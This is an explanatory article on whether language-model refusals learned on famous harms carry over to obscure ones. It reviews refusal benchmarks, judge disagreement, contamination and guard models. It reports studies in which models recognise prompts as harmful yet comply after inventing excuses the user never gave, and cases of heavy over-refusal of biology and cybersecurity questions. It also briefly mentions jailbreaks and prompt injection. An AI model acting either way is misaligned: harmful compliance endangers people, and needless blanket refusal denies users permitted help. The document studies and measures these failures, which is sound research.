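# Do AI refusals learned on well-known harms extend to obscure ones?

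## What the question asks and the background it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious damage. Developers therefore train them to refuse certain requests. Bomb-making is the standard example, and a mainstream chatbot will usually refuse a direct request for help with it.

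That behaviour has more than one possible explanation. The model may have learned a general rule, such as "decline when the answer would help someone cause serious harm", or a list of topics and words that tend to occur in the requests its trainers wanted declined. Either would lead it to refuse the same requests about bombs. But only the rule would lead it to refuse an equally dangerous request that few people would think of and that nobody put into the training examples. Asking whether refusals learned on well-known harms extend to obscure ones therefore means asking whether real models have learned the rule or the list or, more likely, what mixture of the two they have learned.

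### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, which gives it no particular tendency to refuse requests. In *refusal training*, which comes afterwards, developers collect harmful requests, pair each one with a response that declines it, and adjust the model until it produces such responses itself. The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the traditional form as a two-way decision in which the model should comply fully with a safe prompt and refuse an unsafe one.

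*Preference training* usually follows. People or another model compare two responses to the same request, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. If the raters favour refusals for harmful requests and helpful answers for harmless ones, the model can learn both behaviours without anyone writing an ideal response.

Both methods use a finite set of examples, which leaves other requests unseen, as *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) points out. A request is *in-distribution* if it resembles the training examples and *out-of-distribution* if it differs from them in wording, topic or the knowledge needed to understand it. Training corrects the model's behaviour only on the examples, so if a general rule and a list of words would lead to the same responses on all of them, success in training doesn't show which one the model learned. Developers rarely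 publish their safety data, so outside researchers can guess that a request is out-of-distribution for a commercial model but usually cannot check.

### How researchers score refusals

Researchers usually measure refusals with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of requests given to many models. A *judge*, typically another language model following written instructions, labels each response as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer. The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A model that gives harmful answers to 30 of 200 harmful requests has a rate of 15%. Many papers call this the "attack success rate", even when the user asks plainly.

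These figures are surprisingly sensitive to the choice of judge. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 openly downloadable models through four benchmarks and had two judges from different developers label the responses. The judges agreed closely on refusals of harmless requests (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (0.356). One model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. The disagreements were concentrated in answers that gave help indirectly or with disclaimers. So a gap of one percentage point between well-known and obscure harms could come from the choice of judge alone. That choice is less likely to explain a gap of twenty or thirty points, though a judge that knows little about an obscure subject could still mislabel many answers.

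### What makes a harm obscure

Whether a harm counts as well known or obscure here depends on its *salience*, meaning how familiar it is to the public and how often it appears in safety data. Familiarity and frequency usually go together, since people who write safety examples tend to start from harms they have heard of, but a scandal may be in the newspapers for a month and never appear in a training set.

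*Severity* is how much damage the harm would do, and it varies independently of salience. Bomb-making is both famous and severe. Nearly everyone knows that downloading a pirated film is against the rules, but it does little damage. Forging a dam's inspection records could kill many people, but few would list it as a danger. Passing off a shop-bought marrow as home-grown at a village show is both obscure and trivial.

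The distinction matters because a well-designed model should be more willing to help with the marrow than with the bomb. A lower refusal rate on obscure, mild harms than on famous, severe ones may therefore be proper. A fair test holds severity roughly constant and varies salience. This is hard to do because people rate the severity, and they may well rate a familiar danger as worse.

A request can have low salience in three ways, and they fail for different reasons.

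**Missing alarm words.** A request can describe a familiar harm without using *alarm words*, which are words with openly violent, criminal or sensitive connotations. For example, someone who wants help moving a grandparent's savings into their own account before the grandparent notices is describing theft, even if the word never appears. A model that misses this may be showing *lexical overfitting*, which means that it reacts to particular words instead of to what the request means. Yuan and colleagues give a similar case, in which they asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, for the same pyrotechnic information in two ways. It refused the request whose phrasing suggested bad intent and fully answered the other. The information was identical, so its danger cannot explain the difference. But this is a single pair, and the request that o3 answered could have come from someone with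 a legitimate interest in fireworks. To separate the effect of wording from that of intent, a researcher needs many pairs that differ in wording but not in intent. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early contrast set, covers the opposite case, harmless questions that contain alarm words.

**A rarely tested category.** Anyone who reads a plainly worded request to forge dam inspection records can see what is wrong with it, but the safety data may contain nothing like it. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect an effect of this sort in their own results, where models protected racial and religious groups more strongly than disabled people. They suggest that safety datasets concentrate on "publicly salient categories", but say they cannot verify this from the models' behaviour. They are right, because models can do badly on a category for other reasons, including vaguer test prompts. Comparing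 refusal rates across categories can show a gap, but to show that missing training examples caused it, a researcher has to deliberately leave one kind of harm out of the training data and test on it afterwards. The omitted kind of harm is called a *held-out category*.

**Specialist knowledge.** Some requests look dangerous only to a reader who knows the field. Most people cannot tell from a systematic chemical name whether the substance is a food additive or an explosive. A model might fail to refuse such a request because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it when deciding whether to refuse. Older benchmarks such as AdvBench cannot distinguish these two causes, since most of their requests take little expertise to understand. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) set out to fill this gap in *SoSBENCH*, using hazards drawn from government and international regulations.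 Tests that use specialist requests also need to check whether the model understands the terms.

One request can be obscure in all three ways, and when a model fails on such a request, it is hard to tell which kind of obscurity was the cause. This is the main reason for testing the three kinds separately.

### Why a model might answer

A model may answer an obscure and dangerous request for at least four reasons, which require different remedies. One possible reason is that its refusal training did not extend to that harm.

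The model may not have recognised the harm. Researchers test for recognition in two ways. They ask the model directly whether the request is safe, or they look in its internal activity for a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If neither test finds evidence of recognition, the model probably did not recognise the harm.

A model may also recognise the harm and answer anyway. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models that had been given extra training in step-by-step reasoning on harmless material such as mathematics and code. The models were tested on 313 unambiguously harmful prompts that used no trickery. They answered fewer than 5% of the prompts harmfully before the extra training and 60–95% afterwards. Yet when asked to classify the same prompts, the retrained models still labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. In many of the harmful cases, the written reasoning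 included an excuse the user had never offered, such as that the user might be a security professional.

But Yong and Bach also looked inside one of these models and found that its internal signal of harmfulness weakened as the excuses accumulated. A model's ability to label a prompt unsafe when asked is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about its internal state when it answers.

*SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar split from internal measurements. A language model passes text through a stack of processing layers, and the models in this experiment skip some of them to save computation. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 already registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still ended in a harmful answer. In individual cases, changing one later decision about whether to run a layer reversed the outcome. Because the models skip layers, the proportion may not carry over to ordinary chatbots. Neither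 study set out to test obscure harms, but they show that a model can recognize a harm and still not refuse, so a researcher has to measure recognition separately before attributing a non-refusal to obscurity. Wang and colleagues suggest that some models know a request is harmful and comply to please the user, but they say this remains a hypothesis without an independent measure of recognition.

A third possibility is that the developer's policy permits the answer. Yuan and colleagues describe a change in OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour. Under the older version, the decision depended on whether the user sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods when asked how car thieves operate. A benchmark whose judge counts any engagement with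 the topic as a failure will record a permitted answer as harmful compliance. This mismatch probably affects specialist subjects more than famous crimes, because chemists and security engineers ask alarming-sounding questions as part of their work and policies allow for that.

Finally, a model may not refuse but still give a useless answer that is vague, wrong or garbled. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) therefore has its judge score whether the model explicitly refused, how convincing the response was, and how specific it was. Wang and colleagues keep repetitive and unclear responses in the total without counting them as refusals, so a model's refusals and its harmful answers need not add up to 100%. Useless answers matter most for obscure harms. A weak model may have a low harmful compliance rate on a specialist topic only because it does not know enough to help. The rate can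 then rise in a more capable successor even if its refusals are no worse.

### Counting wrongful refusals too

A model that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of zero. It passes every test of harm, on obscure topics as well as famous ones, and it is no use to anyone. Researchers therefore also measure *over-refusal*, the declining of harmless requests, which often happens because a request contains alarm words. Al Hasan and Biswas write the two measures as conditional probabilities:

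- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)
- harmful compliance rate = P(harmful answer | harmful request)

Across the 21 models, the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). With so few models, the data would also fit a moderate correlation in either direction, so it is too strong to call the rates independent. Still, a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee that a model refuses the right requests. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless requests but still answered 11.70% of harmful ones harmfully, while the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%.

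A weak correlation across models from many developers also doesn't rule out a trade-off when one developer adjusts its own model. Anthropic reported that on cybersecurity test cases for its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. For Claude Opus 5, however, it reported high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model.

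Harmless comparison questions for obscure harms have to come from the same obscure subject. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A system like that would score almost perfectly on a test made up only of biological hazards, but the score would not show whether its refusals extend to unfamiliar dangers or it simply blocks the whole subject. Such blocks often come from a *guard model*, a separate classifier that screens prompts or responses for harm, so a researcher who sees only the final output may wrongly attribute the refusal to the main model. Anthropic has since reported fewer false alarms from the classifiers around Fable 5.1, while accepting that they still block some benign uses.

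### The order of the tests

The first step is to examine the benchmark, because a high score on mostly well-known harms doesn't show whether a model refuses obscure ones. Next come tests that vary the wording while keeping the intent fixed, followed by tests on hazards that only a specialist would spot. Comparing categories of harm shows where the model refuses less often, and experiments that leave a category out of training can then establish whether missing examples are the cause. Measurements inside the model help distinguish harms it fails to recognise from harms it recognises but assists with anyway. The last step is to decide how to change the training, which depends partly on that distinction.

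## Checking which harms a benchmark contains

A developer may report that its model refuses 98% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. How much that result shows about obscure harms depends on how many of the requests concern them. If only 2% do, the model could answer all of those and still score 98%.

Anyone who has the prompts can check for this with an audit in five steps:

1. Label every prompt with a narrow topic, such as wildlife trafficking, and avoid broad ones such as "illegal activity".
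2. Count the prompts under each topic.
3. Find the near-duplicates and group them.
4. Compare the topics with a list of harms that someone drew up without looking at benchmarks.
5. Check whether the models under test could have seen the prompts in training.

The first four steps need little more than the text of the prompts. The fifth is harder, since outsiders seldom see the training data.

### How four common benchmarks came about

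AdvBench is the oldest of four sets of harmful requests that researchers on refusals use heavily. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) created it for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, to test an automated way of defeating refusals. They wrote 50 examples and had an "uncensored" model, one without the usual refusals, generate similar ones. AdvBench contains 520 short commands with no topic labels.

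Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* more deliberately. They summarized the usage policies of four AI companies and used the summary to write harmful requests by hand. HarmBench has 510 of these: 200 standard requests, 100 for copyrighted text, 100 "contextual" requests that come with a background document, and 110 that come with an image. Its seven subject categories include cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological weapons. Mazeika and colleagues justify the categories by pointing to regulatory debates and high-profile lawsuits, which comes close to choosing harms because they are prominent. They also removed or altered requests that people might well make for good reasons. This is sensible, but it probably leaves fewer requests on specialist subjects, where such requests are common.

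StrongREJECT has 313 prompts in six categories, with at least 50 in each. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, a prompt was included only if the leading models of the time already refused it and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The first condition suits the set's purpose, which is to measure *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. But it makes the set a poor tool for discovering harms that models fail to refuse, because any prompt those leading models failed to refuse was excluded.

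Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench* to correct the uneven coverage of earlier prompt sets. It has 440 prompts, ten for each of 44 topics. Five topics concern hate speech, 19 concern crimes or civil wrongs, 15 are "potentially inappropriate" subjects such as political campaigning, and five are kinds of advice that a model may not be qualified to give.

The four sets are not independent, so a model that does well on all of them has passed fewer than four separate tests. Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's standard requests partly on AdvBench, and about 10% of StrongREJECT comes directly from AdvBench. Xie and colleagues drew on ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, but rewrote or added so many prompts that only 26 of their 440 are identical to earlier ones.

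### Labelling and counting the topics

A benchmark with a broad category such as "illegal activities" seems to cover wildlife trafficking even if every prompt in that category is about theft. Xie and colleagues broke such categories into narrower ones and had OpenAI's GPT-4 assign the prompts of the ten earlier datasets to them. Four of the authors reviewed the prompts that fitted nowhere and decided whether to add a topic or split an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed the list needed no more changes.

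The counts were very uneven. Fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes had a disproportionate share of the prompts, while self-harm, crimes involving animals and the exposure of personal information had few. Self-harm appeared less than a third as often as fraud. Xie and colleagues argue that failures on the less common topics could do equally serious damage, though they did not measure severity.

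Searching for words is a cruder way to count, but it is quick and anyone can repeat it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts (4.6%) mention a bomb. "Insider trading" appears in 19 prompts and "government database" in 17, so these three terms account for up to 60 prompts, or 11.5% of the benchmark. SORRY-Bench has a single topic for the illegal making and distribution of drugs, guns, bombs, and biological and nuclear weapons, with ten of its 440 prompts (2.3%), about half the share that bombs alone have in AdvBench.

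Word searches can overcount or undercount a harm. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* describes all 24 prompts as requests for bomb-making instructions, but at least one is about using a bomb, not building one. A search for "bomb" would also miss any prompt about explosives that doesn't use the word.

Even perfect counts would measure only half of salience, because they leave out public familiarity. Self-harm was rare in the ten datasets, but nearly everyone knows it is a danger. If a model did worse on self-harm than on fraud, the cause might be the shortage of examples but could not be public unfamiliarity.

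Neither Xie and colleagues nor Lermen and colleagues measured how well the public knows each harm. A small test by Mazeika and colleagues comes closest. One of them took 20 random requests from each of three datasets and spent ten minutes searching Google for the requested material. The searches succeeded for 55% of the requests from MaliciousInstruct, 50% of those from AdvBench and none of HarmBench's contextual requests. With 20 requests per dataset, a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%, so the test cannot show whether the first two datasets differ.

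It also measures whether an answer is easy to find, not whether the harm is famous. One of the contextual requests supplies a profile of an invented voter and asks for a personalised email that makes a false claim about an election. No search engine will return that email, but election disinformation is one of the best-known harms. Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks succeeded considerably more often on contextual requests than on the rest. Unfamiliarity may not explain this difference, because the contextual requests are also longer and laid out differently. The averages come mostly from deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence of how models respond to plain requests.

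To measure properly how well known each harm is, researchers would probably have to start by asking members of the public which harms they have heard of and, separately, how bad they think each one is. They could then compare the answers with the topic counts and look for harms where the two don't match, as seems to be the case for self-harm.

### Finding the near-duplicates

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench. They scored the similarity of every pair of prompts within each dataset. A prompt counted as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold, and as unique otherwise. For comparison, they ran the same check on equally large samples of GSM8K, a widely used collection of maths problems.

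At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical to another prompt. Over 11% still were at 0.99, where the texts are almost exact copies. HarmBench came out much better, though it was still more repetitive than the maths problems:

| Dataset | Unique at a threshold of 0.85 | Threshold needed for 85% to be unique |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | about 11% | 0.99 |
| Maths problems, same number | nearly 94% | 0.85 |
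| HarmBench | 84% | 0.90 |
| Maths problems, same number | 96.5% | 0.80 |

The maths baseline may exaggerate the contrast somewhat. A maths problem usually runs to several sentences with its own names and quantities, whereas an AdvBench prompt is one command, and many of the commands open in the same way. Two short commands with a shared opening can score as very similar even if they ask for different harms. But this cannot fully explain the contrast, since many of the 24 bomb prompts differ from each other by only a few words.

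These figures could mean that AdvBench has too many famous harms, or only that it repeats itself. Golchin and Wetter take the second view. They leave topic diversity out of their analysis because, they say, most dataset creators handle it well. They offer no count to support this, and the count by Xie and colleagues suggests otherwise. However, Xie and colleagues seem to have counted the prompts before removing duplicates, so repetition could account for part of the unevenness they found.

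A benchmark can be very repetitive without containing any famous harms, as a set of 500 near-identical prompts about forged dam inspections would be. In AdvBench the two faults at least overlap, because the expressions that recur most often refer to bombs, hacking, identity theft and insider trading. An auditor can find out how much each contributes by reducing every group of near-duplicates to one prompt and counting the topics again. If famous harms still dominate, the choice of topics is at fault; otherwise, their dominance came mostly from repetition. Without this second count, the duplication figures are strong evidence that AdvBench is repetitive but only weak evidence about how famous its harms are.

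Repetition does its own damage, because it makes a score look more precise than it is. If a model refuses one request, it will probably refuse a light rewording of it too, so the second prompt adds little information. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this, which applies when the clusters are of equal size:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each cluster of similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on prompts from the same cluster. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might have 520 prompts in 104 clusters of five, with ρ = 0.8. The divisor is then 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 520 prompts give about as much information as 124 independent ones. If a model refuses 90% of them, the 95% margin of error is about ±5.3 percentage points. Treating the prompts as independent would give a margin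 of only ±2.6 points.

The correlation in this formula is between outcomes, so an auditor has to estimate it from how models respond. Golchin and Wetter's thresholds cannot replace it because they apply to similarity between texts. Correlation can greatly reduce the effective size of a large cluster. If the 24 bomb prompts formed one cluster with a correlation of 0.8, they would count as about 1.2 independent prompts.

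### Comparing coverage with an outside list

Comparing benchmarks with each other cannot reveal a harm that they all omit. This is true even of SORRY-Bench, which has 44 topics. Xie and colleagues started from the categories of earlier benchmarks and revised them until every earlier prompt fit into one, so a harm that nobody had written a prompt about could not have led to a new topic.

Using an algorithm to find the topics doesn't solve the problem either. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, tried this on five other benchmarks: AEGIS 2.0, AILuminate, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and a set from the company GretelAI. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, reduced the lists to points on a plane and grouped nearby points. Six clusters fitted best, including hate, self-harm, illegal weapons,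 privacy and criminal planning. They were moderately distinct, scoring 0.470 on a scale where 0 means overlap and 1 perfect separation.

GretelAI's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm, one of the topics that Xie and colleagues had found to be scarce. Whether a topic is rare therefore depends on which datasets a developer uses, so counts from one collection may not hold for another.

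An analysis like this is likely to miss obscure harms, because an algorithm that sorts thousands of prompts into six clusters puts a handful of unusual requests in the nearest large cluster. Bennion and colleagues had GPT-4 name each cluster from four of its prompts. The possible labels were the categories of AEGIS 2.0, itself one of the five benchmarks, and "Other", which GPT-4 never used. They also acknowledge that they accepted a looser statistical standard, 85% confidence instead of the conventional 95%. Style may also have affected the clusters, since the typical prompt was over 700 characters long in two of the benchmarks and under 140 in the other three.

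The list therefore has to come from outside the benchmarks, for instance from criminal law, safety regulations or accident investigations. Jiang and colleagues drew on regulations for their specialist hazards, and AIR-Bench 2024 takes its categories from regulations and company policies. An auditor would write down the harms first, then search the benchmark for each specific harm rather than its broader category. Forged dam inspections would count as fraud in most taxonomies, and a benchmark may well have dozens of fraud prompts with none about safety records.

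Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) tested only risks that their developers had defined in advance. Another 33 searched for new instances of risks that researchers already understood. Five covered documented problems that safety work tends to ignore, and two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 of the 210 stated which risks they left out.

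In this review, "known" means known to researchers, so the 81% would include a benchmark made up entirely of forged dam inspections. The figure suggests that few benchmark authors look for harms that nobody has listed yet, but it doesn't show that benchmarks favour famous harms. The review's data on severity matter more for comparing famous and obscure harms. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. A researcher who wants to vary how famous a harm is while holding severity constant will usually have to grade the severity from scratch.

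### How composition changes the score

The mix of topics in a benchmark can strongly affect a model's score. Suppose a benchmark has 90 prompts about well-known harms and 10 about obscure ones, and a model refuses 99% of the former and 60% of the latter. The pooled score, which counts every prompt equally, is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60 = 95.1%. If the two groups count equally, the same refusals give a score of (99 + 60) / 2 = 79.5%. Fixing every failure on the obscure harms would raise the pooled score by only four points, to 99.1%.

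It is better to report the refusal rates for well-known and obscure harms separately than to argue over which average is right, but ten obscure prompts are too few to give a useful rate. Six refusals out of ten are compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from roughly 26% to 88%. If an audit finds only ten obscure prompts, the main conclusion is that the benchmark needs more of them.

Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how common such requests are in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, they combine a refusal rate of 97.8% on self-harm with a prevalence of 0.05%, which gives about one unrefused request in 90,000. For hate speech the rates are 95.1% and 0.14%, or about one in 15,000. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often users will run into a failure, but few people ask about obscure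 harms, so the product for those harms will be tiny even if the model never refuses. Yu and colleagues also want benchmarks to take account of severity, which would have to provide nearly all the weight given to rare but disastrous harms.

SORRY-Bench gives each topic the same number of prompts, which is also a form of weighting. Its five advice topics, which include medical, legal and financial advice, make up 50 of the 440 prompts. A model that gave ordinary advice on these topics and refused everything else would have a harmful compliance rate of 11.4%, even though many developers permit such answers. Of the more than 50 models that Xie and colleagues tested, only Gemini-1.5-Flash refused all the advice prompts. The balanced design avoids overcounting fraud, but it gives legal advice the same weight as terrorism.

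Perhaps as a result, two models can rank in a different order from one benchmark to the next. Xie and colleagues list harmful compliance rates on HarmBench of 0.8% for Llama-2-7b-chat and 33.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo-1106. On SORRY-Bench, Llama's rate is 13.86% and GPT-3.5's is 10.68%. They warn against comparing the benchmarks directly, because the benchmarks differ in settings and scoring as well as prompts.

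Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that disagreement of this kind is common. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. For each pair of the remaining benchmarks, they calculated how closely their rankings of the models agreed, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning mostly agreed with each other. Correlations for refusal benchmarks varied widely and were often close to zero or negative.

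A different mix of harms is one possible cause, but Desai and colleagues did not test for it, and they point out that refusal may not be a single trait. They did test the effect of scoring format across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A shared format (multiple choice, exact matching or a language-model judge) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they only separated benchmarks that use a language-model judge from all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared subject no longer predicted agreement. So a researcher comparing a benchmark of famous harms with one of obscure harms needs to use the same format and judge for both.

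### Checking whether the models have seen the prompts

Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in training data, by accident or on purpose. Researchers call this *contamination*. Xie and colleagues list it as a limitation of their benchmark and suggest keeping a portion private. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of HarmBench's requests for development and 410 for testing, and they forbid tuning on the test portion. But people can follow this rule only if they know about it, and it doesn't prevent software from collecting the test requests along with other web pages for training.

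Contamination can distort a comparison between famous and obscure harms. Published prompts lean towards certain well-known topics, and a model might refuse them at a high rate because its developer trained on them. A researcher who then writes new prompts about obscure harms and finds a lower refusal rate may attribute the difference to obscurity, even if the model would have refused new prompts about bombs no more often.

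Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that he created for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop in accuracy. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a fall of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but it classified only 56.2% of the public prompts correctly.

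Part of these drops comes from the make-up of the two sets. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard model that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it will score better on the public set even if it is equally bad at catching harm in both. Young also reports each model's accuracy on harmless and harmful prompts overall. If a model was equally accurate on the harmless prompts in both sets, one can work out roughly what share of the harmful prompts it caught in each:

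| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The mix explains nearly all of the 26-point drop for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B but none of the drop for Qwen3Guard, which must have had some other cause.

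That could be memorisation, or the new prompts could have been harder. They were certainly different in kind, since Young wrote most of them to sound like professional requests, for example from a researcher or a company's security staff. He acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to succeed. In his results for all the models combined, disguise evidently made prompts harder whether or not they were public. The error rate was between 9% and 28%, depending on the category, on the plainly worded requests of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. It was about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks and 97% on the new prompts with a business framing.

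Difficulty alone explains Qwen3Guard's result less well. Most of the harmful public prompts were jailbreaks, which the other guard models often missed, and Qwen3Guard caught around nine in ten of them. If its only advantage were recognizing disguised requests, it should have kept its lead on the new prompts. Instead it fell behind Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, an IBM model of the same size, which caught fewer of the public prompts and raised only slightly more false alarms. The new set has only 135 harmful prompts, so the estimates are rough, but the reversal suggests that some of Qwen3Guard's advantage was specific to published material. It may have been trained on those prompts or on others in the same style. Young says he cannot prove contamination, and most likely both difficulty and contamination contributed.

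The 57.2 points do not measure how much worse models do on obscure harms. The new prompts were mainly disguised, and many concerned familiar topics such as corporate espionage and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). The test also measured whether guard models classify prompts correctly, which is different from refusing them in conversation.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more dramatic result, but it is weaker evidence. A detector called protectai-v2 classified all 50 prompts correctly in a set that overlapped with public data, then caught none of the harmful requests among 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper attributes this to memorisation. But the first set tested for jailbreaks and *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will process, while the second consists of plain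 requests. A detector trained to spot tricks may pass over a plain request because it contains none. JailbreakBench is also the unseen set here, whereas for Young it was part of the public one. Whether a prompt counts as new depends on the model and on when its developers collected the training data, which outsiders often don't know.

The cleanest way to separate the effect of having seen a prompt in training from the effect of a harm's obscurity is to write new prompts about both well-known and obscure harms, match them for directness, length and severity, and keep them private until the test is over. If a model does as well on the new prompts about well-known harms as on the published ones, memorisation is not inflating its score. A lower refusal rate on the obscure harms would then have to come from the harms themselves or the words people use to describe them.

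## Testing whether refusals follow words or intent

Requests about obscure harms tend to lack the words associated with well-known harms. If a model refuses them less often, the cause could be the unfamiliar harm or just the missing words. To tell which, a researcher first has to measure how much wording affects refusals when the harm stays the same.

### The two-by-two test

In the simplest design, the researcher sorts requests into four groups by whether they are harmful and whether they contain alarm words, then measures the refusal rate in each group. Each cell in the invented example below shows a typical request and the refusal rate for its whole group.

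| | With alarm words | Without alarm words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Help me steal my grandmother's savings": 98% | "Help me move my grandmother's savings into my account before she notices": 60% |
| Harmless | "How do I stop a thief stealing my grandmother's savings?": 30% | "Help my grandmother move her savings to a better account": 1% |

When requests contain alarm words, the model refuses 98% of harmful ones and 30% of harmless ones, a difference of 68 percentage points. Without alarm words, it refuses 60% and 1%, a difference of 59 points. The average effect of intent is therefore 63.5 points. Alarm words raise the refusal rate by 38 points for harmful requests and 29 points for harmless ones, an average of 33.5 points.

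This model's refusals depend more on intent than on wording, but wording still matters a lot. The model fails to refuse 2% of harmful requests that contain alarm words and 40% of those that don't.

Many safety tests would miss this. A developer who tests only alarming harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones will see refusal rates of 98% and 1%. The 97-point gap is the sum of the two average effects (63.5 + 33.5), but the developer can't work out the size of each effect from those two rates alone. A model that responded only to wording could produce the same gap as one that responded only to intent. The other two groups are more useful because a model would refuse different requests depending on whether it followed wording or intent. The model refuses 60% of the plainly worded harmful requests and 30% of the alarming harmless ones, whereas a model that responded only to wording would refuse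 more of the harmless ones.

Percentage points can mislead near 0% and 100%, since a model that already refuses everything in a group can't refuse more. Some researchers therefore use logistic regression, which measures effects in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the refusal rate. In the example, the average effects are about 4.9 for intent and 3.6 for words, so the words look considerably more important than they did in percentage points.

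### One shortcut, two kinds of error

The invented model refuses 30% of the harmless requests that sound alarming and fails to refuse 40% of the harmful ones that don't. It seems too cautious in one case and too lax in the other, but a single shortcut could produce both errors. Suppose the model adds up the evidence and refuses when the total passes a threshold:

refuse if a × (signs of harmful intent) + b × (alarm words) > t

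If b is large compared with a, alarm words alone can push a harmless request over the threshold t, while a harmful request without them stays below it. Lowering t catches more of the harmful requests but increases over-refusal, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, a developer has to change the weights.

Refusal training could easily teach a model to rely too much on alarm words compared with harmful intent, because the two usually occur together in the training examples. The shortcut may also extend beyond alarm words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models also learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts of harmful training prompts, such as everyday events and ways of asking for help.

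This picture might also explain why Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The two rates should move in opposite directions among models that differ only in t. But moving weight from intent to words tends to increase both kinds of error, so the rates should rise and fall together if models differ only in how they divide the weight between a and b. If models differ in both respects, the two patterns could roughly cancel. This is only a conjecture, and some of those models probably gave harmful answers because they had little refusal training.

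### From toxicity classifiers to XSTest

Researchers had found the same shortcut in simpler systems before chatbots became common. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to spot toxic ones. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If the share of toxic comments in the training data was similar to the 9.6% in the test set, about 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), so treating the word as a warning sign worked fairly well on that data.

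To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues put identity words into fixed sentences, half of them toxic and half harmless. In the resulting 77,000 examples, the word and the meaning varied independently, much as in the two-by-two test. They also tried to reduce the problem by training on 4,620 more passages that contained the affected words and were assumed to be harmless. The probability that the classifier would score a random toxic test sentence above a random harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered it to 0.946, so the improvement did not come from extra data alone.

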